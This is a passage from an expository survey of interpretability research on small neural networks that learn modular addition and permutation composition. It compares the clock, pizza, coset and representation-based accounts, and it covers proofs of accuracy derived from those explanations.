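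The earlier example with p = 7 illustrates the effect of the extra factor. To add 2 and 4, average their points (−0.22, 0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The midpoint is (−0.56, 0.27), which lies at 154.3° and 0.62 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 308.6°, the place for 6. (The recipe with absolute values gives 307°, which is close enough.) To add 0 and 3, average (1, 0) and (−0.90, 0.43). This midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), at 77.1° and only 0.22 from the centre. Doubling gives 154.3°, the place for 3. With exact doubling, the logits are:

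| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for 2 + 4 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Logit for 0 + 3 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The correct answer scores highest in both rows, by margins of 0.23 and 0.08. The clock algorithm has a margin of 0.38 for every pair of inputs. The pizza algorithm matches that margin only when the two inputs are equal.

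### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The margin shrinks because 0 and 3 lie almost opposite each other. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. All three pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a network that averages the points can't distinguish them, even though their sums are 8, 10 and 0 (modulo 12). If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. With p = 59, two numbers 29 steps apart have a midpoint just 0.027 from the centre, so a little noise can change the answer.

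Changing the weights after the averaging can't solve this, because Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, every neuron that relies on this circle therefore receives almost no signal from it. They define the pizza algorithm by this factor in the logits rather than by any particular arrangement of neurons.

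Using more than one circle helps. Two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite each other on the k = 1 circle, but they are neighbours on the k = 2 circle, where their midpoint is 0.999 from the centre. Like the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm needs several frequencies to widen the margin, but it also needs them to cover the pairs that each circle handles badly.

### Evidence from two networks

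Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention network, which they call Model A, with an ordinary transformer, Model B. They conclude that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock, although one sentence in their paper swaps the labels. Each network has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Both networks' embeddings consist of circles, so the evidence for different algorithms has to come from how the networks use them.

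| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two embeddings have the same effect. A gradient lists how fast a logit changes as each number in an embedding changes. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, Zhong and colleagues calculated the gradient of c's logit with respect to a's embedding and with respect to b's. They then took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and averaged it over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

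In the pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving a's point depends on the position of b's point, and vice versa. The angle between the gradients on a circle is w(a − b), so an ideal clock's score would average zero over all pairs.

This test can rule out the clock algorithm, but it is weak evidence for the pizza algorithm. Model A was almost certain to pass, because constant attention adds the embeddings whatever the network learns. Its score is slightly below 100%, probably because a side path carries b's embedding past the attention layer. Model B's score of 33% is also well above the zero that an ideal clock would get.

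Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is a ratio. The numerator is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over the 59 possible differences. The denominator is the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence.

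An exact pizza with one circle has a distance irrelevance of 0, because its correct logits depend only on the distance between the inputs. With p = 7, they are 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for inputs that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps apart. An exact clock has no score, because its correct logits are all equal and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore reflects how its logits differ from an exact clock's. If the two metrics disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

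They also ran both networks on one circle at a time, using principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The first two components formed one circle, the next two another, and so on. Each run kept only one of these pairs and left the rest of the network unchanged. With its first circle alone, Model A answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

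The one-circle versions of Model A can be compared directly with the two formulas. The table gives the share of the variance across all 205,379 logits that each formula explains.

| Frequency of the circle | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The clock formula fits fairly well even though it is the wrong description, because it differs from the pizza formula only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. It would explain about 80% of the variance even in perfect pizza logits. The pizza formula's near-perfect fit is much stronger evidence than gradient symmetricity, since nothing in Model A's design guarantees that fit.

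As the clock formula predicts, the correct logits in the one-circle versions of Model B did not vary with a − b. However, they did vary with a + b, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles accurately, but that the final scoring becomes uneven when the other circles are missing.

Model A also had three smaller circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main circles. The researchers call these accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so numbers that are almost opposite on the main circle almost coincide on the accompanying one. The midpoint there already lies on the line at the summed angle w(a + b), which means the network can score it without doubling anything. It does so with a minus sign, and the contribution to the logit is

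−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 0 + 3 modulo 7, the accompanying pizza adds 0.90 to the correct answer, four times as much as the main pizza does. If the inputs are equal, it subtracts 1, but the main pizza is strongest there, so the correct answer still leads if the subtraction is scaled down. When the accompanying pizza has half the weight of the main one, the margin for 0 + 3 rises from 0.08 to 0.25, and the margins for all pairs lie between 0.19 and 0.28.

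Deleting these extra circles from the finished Model A lowers its accuracy only to 99.7%. They seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network that had made 600 passes through its training data, deleting one such circle lowered the accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form early to make up for the weaknesses of the main ones and later shrink because of weight decay.

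### What decides between the clock and the pizza

To find out when networks learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues introduced a hyperparameter called the attention rate, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, all blending weights are 1, as in Model A, and at 1 the network has ordinary attention, as in Model B. In between, each blending weight is a mixture of 1 and the ordinary attention weight.

They trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with a fixed width of 128 (the length of the embedding) and then with random widths from 32 to 512. They kept the networks that had circular embeddings and answered all the unseen sums correctly. Most of these had either the low distance irrelevance of a pizza or the low gradient symmetricity of a clock. Low attention rates produced pizzas and high ones produced clocks, with a sharp change from one to the other. The change came at a higher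 attention rate in wider networks, and the boundary between pizzas and clocks was almost a straight line.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the shift to the balance between the network's linear layers and its attention. Widening the network gives the linear layers more capacity, but attention still multiplies by single numbers. If this is right, a wide enough network should be able to learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%.

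Unlike Model A's design, that network's design did not force it to add the embeddings, so training can evidently arrive at the pizza algorithm even when the network can use attention to multiply. One example doesn't show how often this happens. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

Near the boundary, the metrics change quickly but continuously, which suggests that some networks are hybrids. For instance, a network could use the clock algorithm on one circle and the pizza algorithm on another. Zhong and colleagues presented this as a possibility but did not decode such a network in detail.

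The transition still occurred after several changes to the experiment, including a smoother activation function than ReLU, separate embeddings for the first and second number, and an equals sign in the input. How a network combined its inputs made a larger difference. Networks without attention layers that added the two embeddings were more pizza-like if they had an extra layer. Networks with one hidden layer that received the embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, generally had very high distance irrelevance and were less likely to form circles. Their logits were similar to a clock's but not the same, and the researchers left these networks for later study.

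The sharpness of the division depends on the two metrics. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance of up to 0.4 as typical of pizzas, but they used a cutoff of 0.6. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. They recalculated both metrics using every possible input instead of a sample, and neither metric always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. Some overlap is expected even if there are two algorithms, because networks with ordinary attention can learn the pizza.

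### Networks without circles

All of these results concern networks with circular embeddings, but most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained did not have them. The team measured circularity by testing how closely each of the first four principal components follows a wave of a single frequency. A score of 100% means all four are perfect waves. The researchers counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%, and Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

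| Layers in the transformer | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The researchers kept only networks that got every unseen sum right, so the other networks solved the task just as well. In one example, the numbers lay along a line when put in a suitable order. In another, they followed a looping three-dimensional curve like a Lissajous figure, which is traced by combining vibrations of different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues did not decipher these solutions. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that about 40% of the team's networks used some variety of the clock or pizza algorithm, and that the team had not been able to decipher the rest.

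This does not mean that most networks use a third algorithm, because the 99.5% threshold is strict and applies to the embedding, not to the computation that follows. For instance, if two circles are about the same size, a principal component can mix their frequencies, and the network would fail the test even though both circles are intact.

A similar effect may explain some of the strange shapes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attribute the looping curves to plots that pair components of different frequencies. Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other gives a Lissajous figure, even if each would form a circle when paired with a suitable wave of its own frequency. But the circularity test scores each component separately, so pairing alone can't make a network fail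 it. Networks that fail must also have components that are not pure waves.

Other experiments have produced embeddings without circles. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes networks whose embeddings form grids, with the numbers in evenly spaced rows. Networks with circles were consistently more accurate on unseen sums, and among those with grids, the ones with imperfect grids were less accurate. That difference in accuracy can't explain the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose networks without circles were all perfectly accurate on unseen sums.

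### How the neurons double an angle

The eight-neuron recipe proves that a ReLU layer can double an angle, but trained networks use more neurons and less orderly weights. Zhong and colleagues examined in detail one pizza network with two hidden layers and no attention. Removing the second layer's ReLU left the accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so that ReLU was unnecessary. For one of the circles, 44 neurons in the first layer received the sum of the two points. The researchers combined these neurons' outputs using the network's own weights and plotted the result for every direction t. The curve was very close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle. This confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but it didn't explain why 44 seemingly arbitrary sets of weights should have that effect.

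Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the rule behind the weights. They trained 151 constant-attention transformers on addition modulo 59, each with a different seed. In these networks, nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency and has a preferred direction on that circle. If the preferred direction is u, then:

- The neuron's activity is proportional to ReLU(cos(t − u)) when the midpoint lies at angle t. It is highest if the midpoint lies exactly in the preferred direction, and zero if it lies more than 90° away.
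- The neuron's output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2u). It therefore does most to raise the logit of the answer at twice the preferred direction.

A neuron that responds most strongly at 30° supports the answer at 60°. So does one that responds most strongly at 210°, because twice 210° is a full turn plus 60°. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, doubling the neurons' input angles explained more than 99% of the variation in their output angles at frequency 12.

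One neuron can't double an angle by itself, since it is inactive for half of all directions and supports the same answer for all the others. The doubling emerges when many neurons add their contributions. If their preferred directions cover the circle evenly, the total approximates an integral over all directions u from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(t − u)) cos(wc − 2u) du = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

The doubled angle 2t equals w(a + b), up to full turns, so the right-hand side is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). The strength of the neurons' input also depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre, which gives the remaining factor in the pizza formula, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

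An integral is the area under a curve, and numerical integration estimates it by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles. In these networks, each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's preferred direction determines the rectangle's position, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. The recipe with absolute values is the special case of eight neurons whose preferred directions are 45° apart. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier workshop paper by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), presented the result as evidence against the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches that test for features, because here they jointly produce a continuous quantity.

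The main network used four frequencies, and the error of the approximation was only 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues measured this error by trying all inputs. They also derived upper bounds on it from the weights alone. These were much looser, at 48% to 70%, but any bound below 100% is better than assuming that the neurons contribute nothing. The researchers use such bounds to test their understanding. Running a layer on every input is enough to describe what it does, but an explanation of how it works should make it possible to verify that behaviour with less computation.

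The explanation fits most of the 151 networks, though some better than others. In 100 networks, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, and in another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Of the 100, 78 had output angles that closely followed the doubling rule at every main frequency, but only 54 had roughly evenly spaced preferred directions. Even so, the error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 circles in those 100 networks.

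Although these networks average two points and double the angle, as in the pizza algorithm, the clock formula described the main network's logits better, explaining 98% of their variance compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy by splitting ReLU into two parts, ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. For the logits that came from the absolute-value part, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 85%. The z/2 part was therefore making the complete logits look like those of a clock.

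The cause was a weak second frequency in the neurons' inputs. In about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency is exactly twice the main one. It contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), the same formula as for the accompanying pizza. As in the example modulo 7, this term helps with pairs where the main pizza is weak, so the margins are more even and the logits depend much less on the distance between a and b.

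Judged by its complete logits, the main network is closer to a clock, even though its attention is constant and its neurons double an angle. This mismatch complicates the use of logits to identify the algorithm. Model A's logits, by contrast, depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. Weight decay may explain the difference, since Zhong and colleagues set it at 2 and Yip and colleagues at only 0.01. If weight decay removes accompanying pizzas, as the earlier paper conjectures, the weaker setting would leave more of them. But the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the length of training and the presence of an equals sign, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

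## Late 2023 to 2024: three accounts of the same permutation networks

Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that the networks use matrix multiplication for S5. In December 2023, Stander and colleagues argued instead that the neurons sort permutations into blocks called cosets. In October 2024, a third team found both properties in the same neurons, so most of the difference between the two papers lay in their explanations. The papers are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the same training can produce two algorithms.

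### Neurons that respond to cosets

A subgroup is a part of a group that forms a group by itself. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, since doing two of them in a row still leaves 1 in place. Stander and colleagues call this subgroup H1. It divides S5 into five cosets of 24 permutations each, grouped by where they send 1. H5, the subgroup that leaves 5 in place, also has five cosets, grouped by which number they send to 5. Every subgroup has left and right cosets because the order of multiplication matters, and these are the right cosets of H1 and the left cosets of H5. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form both a right coset of H1 and a left coset of H5.

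The simplest coset neurons use the even permutations, a subgroup with only two cosets, even and odd. One neuron computes ReLU(s − t), where s and t are again the signs of the left and right permutations. Its output is 2 if the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, and 0 otherwise. The product is always odd when this neuron is active, and even in two of the three cases when it is inactive. Another neuron, ReLU(t − s), is active in the remaining odd case. The two accounts agree about these neurons because the sign representation assigns each permutation a 1 × 1 matrix whose value shows which coset the permutation is in.

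The sign still leaves 60 possible answers, so the network needs other neurons to find the right one. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, a neuron combines H1 for the left permutation with H5 for the right one. Each permutation contributes a number to the neuron's input:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left permutation sends 1 to k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right permutation sends k to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

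The product sends 1 to 5 only if the left permutation sends 1 to some number k and the right permutation sends k to 5. The two contributions cancel in exactly those cases. For example, if the left permutation sends 1 to 2 and the right one sends 4 to 5, the input is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is active, and the product sends 1 somewhere other than 5.

ReLU outputs zero for half of the mismatches. If the left permutation sends 1 to 4 and the right one sends 2 to 5, the input is −4 and the neuron is inactive, even though the product does not send 1 to 5. Of the 25 combinations, 5 cancel, 10 give a positive input and 10 give a negative one. An active neuron therefore shows that the product does not send 1 to 5, but an inactive one is consistent with either case. A neuron with all the contributions reversed is active for the ten combinations that give the original a negative input.

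There are 25 statements of the form "i goes to j", and the five true ones identify a permutation completely. Each neuron's output weights are lower for the answers it rules out than for the others. Every wrong answer sends at least two numbers to the wrong place, so if the network has neurons for all 25 statements, some of them will lower that answer's logit, but none will lower the correct answer's. Other subgroups of S5, except the even permutations, can serve the same purpose.

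Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the 720 permutations of six objects. They searched the 156 subgroups of S5 and the 1,455 of S6 for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron. They scored each match by summing the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and dividing by the overall variance, so a score of zero means the coset alone determines the input. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of these scored below 0.000001. The neurons came to match cosets as the networks learned to generalize. In one network, a neuron's score fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 between training steps 100,000 and 130,000.

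Deleting the few neurons that didn't fit, those that scored 1 or more, left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The other two still reached 98% and 99%.

### Interventions that fit more than one algorithm

To test the coset account further, Stander and colleagues altered the trained networks in ways whose effects it predicts. Swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin the network, because the H1/H5 neuron uses different information from each permutation, namely where the left one sends 1 and which number the right one sends to 5. Reversing the sign of one embedding should also ruin it, since contributions that used to cancel would add up, but reversing both signs should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then respond to negative inputs as well as positive ones.

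All four predictions came true, but *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern in networks that add modulo 53, which makes the results weaker evidence. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and neither has cosets that would help with addition. McCracken and colleagues later proposed a looser notion, the approximate coset, for such cases. The table gives averages over 128 networks of each kind.

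| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 0.0000000000004 | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

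The modular addition networks start with a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but each change has the same kind of effect in both groups. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement from the absolute value, which had looked like the most distinctive prediction, by splitting ReLU(z) into |z|/2 and z/2, as Yip and colleagues do. Here the z/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons, so using |z| doubles the useful signal. This lowers the loss of any network of this type that already answers nearly every question correctly. The successful interventions don't distinguish the coset account from other accounts, although a failed one would have counted heavily against it.

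### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues also found that their networks' weights were confined to a few irreducible representations and that the logits correlated with the characters of those representations. But they found no representation matrices in the embeddings except those of the sign representation, and they argue that a coset circuit would produce the rest of the earlier evidence as a by-product.

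For example, suppose a network computes the logit for each answer by counting how many of the five numbers that answer sends to the same place as the correct product does, which is equivalent to counting shared cosets. Since the standard character is the number of objects that stay in place minus one, the network's logits differ from those the matrix account predicts only by a constant, which does not affect its answers.

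Other observations fit the coset account better. The matrix account doesn't explain why a neuron's input takes only a few values, or predict how the output weights are organized. Neurons that respond to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons that respond to different subgroups of the same type, such as H1 and H2, often belong to the same representation, but the average correlation between their output weights was −0.002.

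The coset account also had a gap. S5 has far more subgroups than irreducible representations, and a pattern that is constant on a subgroup's cosets usually mixes several representations. For example, one subgroup of S5 consists of the ten symmetries of a regular pentagon. The pattern that marks its members is spread about equally over the two five-dimensional representations, with a small remainder in the sign representation. Yet the neurons that used this subgroup concentrated on one five-dimensional representation or the other, depending on the run. Stander and colleagues took this to suggest that the representation is irrelevant to what the circuit does, but they could not explain why the neurons always settled on one.

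Stander and colleagues cast doubt on the multiplication, but the earlier results about storage still hold. Jeong and colleagues' later experiment makes it hard to regard the representations as incidental.

### The vectors that a representation permutes

Wu and colleagues found the missing step by working out which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. In the standard representation of S5, these combinations involve five particular vectors. Their construction starts with five perpendicular vectors of length 1 in five-dimensional space, one for each object, which the 5 × 5 matrices shuffle. Subtracting the average of the five from each one leaves five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation shuffle these in the same way.

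Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation ρ permute the vectors. They found three-dimensional examples in the weights of trained networks. In a network that learned to compose permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the four corners of a tetrahedron. In a network for the 60 even permutations of five objects, they point to the twelve corners of an icosahedron. In both cases, every matrix of the representation moves each corner to the position of a corner.

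A circuit combines one ρ-set with a fixed vector q. Call the vectors in the set v₁, v₂ and so on, and let a dot stand for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For every ordered pair of vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, the network has a neuron, or several that act as one:

- Its activity for the inputs a and b is ReLU(vᵢ · ρ(a)q − q · ρ(b)vⱼ).
- Its output weight for the answer c is −vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ.

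The circuit's contribution to the logit of c is the sum over all pairs:

−Σ (vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ) × ReLU(vᵢ · ρ(a)q − q · ρ(b)vⱼ)

This formula covers the coset neurons. The dot product vᵢ · ρ(a)q measures how far the transformed q extends along vᵢ. It equals the dot product of the original q with the vector for the place where a sends i. The left permutation can therefore contribute only five different values, the dot products of q with v₁ to v₅. If these are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for v₁ and v₅ is exactly the H1/H5 neuron.

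The output weights depend on vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ, which for the standard representation is 0.8 if c sends i to j and −0.2 if it doesn't. An active neuron therefore lowers the logits of the answers it rules out and slightly raises the others.

With the five values above, the activities of 25 such neurons add up to 40 for any inputs. None of the active neurons rules out the correct answer, so the correct answer's logit is 0.2 × 40 = 8. A wrong answer's logit is lower by the total activity of the neurons that rule it out. That total is at least 2, so no wrong answer has a logit above 6. The circuit works even without the mirror-image neurons that make up for ReLU. The five neuron inputs that concern a given wrong answer add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one must be positive.

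The margin of 2 is the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations because the inputs and the answer affect the logit only through the matrix ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹), which is the identity matrix if c is correct. The logits therefore behave as if the network had multiplied the matrices, although no neuron or group of neurons has to produce ρ(ab) as a separate step.

The formula combines the two earlier accounts. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of entries from the matrices of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on each coset of a subgroup, as Stander and colleagues observed, because all the permutations in a coset send a given vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that a pattern of weights has both properties if and only if it comes from a ρ-set in this way. Neither property is sufficient alone. For example, the standard character is a sum of matrix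 entries, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

The formula also suggests why networks tend to learn the standard representation rather than "standard × sign", which has the same dimension and a larger margin. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for standard × sign has 10 and needs 100. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs, would need 20 vectors and 400 neurons, but the networks had only 128.

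Later theory supports part of this picture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. They proved that, under an approximation that holds while the logits are small, every neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The weights within that representation also take the restricted form that Wu and colleagues had measured. In the standard representation, a neuron could weight the 16 matrix entries in any way, but its final grid of weights is built from just two vectors, like vᵢ and q in the formula. The theorem does not require these vectors to come from a finite set that the group permutes, so it explains the representations but not the cosets.

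### Proving accuracy from an explanation

An explanation can sound complete and still leave out something important. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed testing explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. But the shorter proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so an incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee.

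Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that treated the network's main parts separately took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation needed about 2 million, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70%. Small unexplained deviations were the main obstacle, because their worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next even if their actual effect is negligible. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the method to a small language model, but bounds the error in an approximate description of the model's internal activity rather than the model's accuracy.

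For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network and a proposed explanation, and then works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the idealized network's margin. One pair of inputs is enough, because the margin is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
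4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

If the explanation is wrong, the idealized network is too different from the real one and the program certifies few pairs or none, but any guarantee it does give is still true.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 networks trained on S5. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time needed to find the explanation, so the speedup measures how much the explanation simplifies the network rather than how much time the program saves in practice. For 45 of the 100 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%.

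The earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee by themselves. A similar program based on cosets certified 0% accuracy for every network. Knowing that a neuron's input is constant on cosets doesn't determine which values it takes, and the original description of the coset circuit left out the constants that the network adds to its logits. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without those constants, but the guarantee remained at zero. They acknowledge that a zero guarantee is not strong evidence against the coset account, because their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The good guarantees are more informative, since they would be very hard to obtain from a badly wrong explanation.

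### Networks that the combined account does not explain

The guarantees for the 100 networks clustered near 100% and near 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks matched their formula, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The other 45 did not match it. Coincidentally, 45 is also the number of networks with a guarantee of at least 95%. The mismatches were of two kinds.

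In some networks, the vector q differed between neurons in the same circuit. The argument for equal margins fails for these networks because it requires comparing both permutations against a common q. They tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at an inferior solution. Even so, the different versions of q within each network all lay in a single plane rather than varying at random.

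In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. With the standard representation of S5, for example, a network might lack neurons for some of the 25 statements about where each number goes. These networks still answer accurately. Wu and colleagues don't know exactly how, but they speculate that the neurons approximate the complete sum as the pizza networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral, using a limited number of neurons instead of all the possible ones.

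Such exceptions are common in other groups too. The formula failed to describe 48 of 100 networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78 of 100 trained on the even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were much more frequent in both groups than in S5. For the even permutations, Wu and colleagues doubled the number of neurons to 256 and reduced the weight decay to try to get complete circuits, but this made no significant difference.

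The exceptions are better evidence of real diversity than the original disagreement over matrices and cosets. All the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that belonged to one representation and were constant on cosets. The networks differed in how their neurons worked together, so a researcher who looked only at individual neurons would have judged them all alike.

The networks also differ in which subgroups they use. Every S5 network that Stander and colleagues trained had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons of the H1/H5 type. Many also had neurons for other subgroups, in some cases only one or two per subgroup. Weak universality predicts this pattern, in which each run uses a different selection from one family of circuits. The networks with missing pairs are harder to classify. They may use the same algorithm with fewer neurons, or a different algorithm built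 from the same parts. Deciding between these would require a full account of how the networks work and a criterion for when two computations count as the same.

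## 2025: the argument that clock and pizza are one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as evidence that training can produce different algorithms for the same task. In 2025, two overlapping teams disputed this. In a NeurIPS paper, McCracken and colleagues described a general recipe for modular addition that covers both algorithms. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared the shapes that neuron activity forms inside the networks, including the original Models A and B. They found that the two networks are more alike than their names suggest. It is less clear that they use one algorithm, because the recipe leaves out much of what separated the clock from the pizza.

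### Addition by remainders

The recipe takes its name from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a large modular sum into several small ones. Suppose the task is to add 50 and 51 modulo 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor, two smaller sums are enough:

- Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the answer leaves remainder 3. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
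- Modulo 13, the inputs are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer leaves remainder 10. It must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

Only 10 is on both lists, and it is the right answer because 50 + 51 = 101 = 91 + 10. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

A neuron can detect a coset with a wave. If the modulus is 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same height at 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use the theorem in this way whenever the modulus had suitable factors, and their early networks seemed to prefer frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that did not divide the modulus, and neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency divided it.

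They therefore loosened the definition. An approximate coset is a set of numbers in consecutive places on one of the network's circles. One circle in Model A, which adds modulo 59, has frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it one place round this circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore in consecutive places and form an approximate coset centred on 0. A wave of this frequency that peaks at 0 with a height of 1 still has a height of 0.99 at 52 and 7, and 0.98 at 45 and 14. Its height is almost the same at all five numbers, whereas it would be identical across an exact coset. This extends the idea to prime moduli, which have no useful exact cosets.

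### The simple neuron

The recipe is built from what McCracken and colleagues call simple neurons. Each has one frequency k, a preferred first input a₀ and a preferred second input b₀. Here n is the modulus, which need not be prime, and w = 2πk/n as before.

- Before ReLU, the neuron's input is cos(w(a − a₀)) + cos(w(b − b₀)).
- Its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − a₀ − b₀)).

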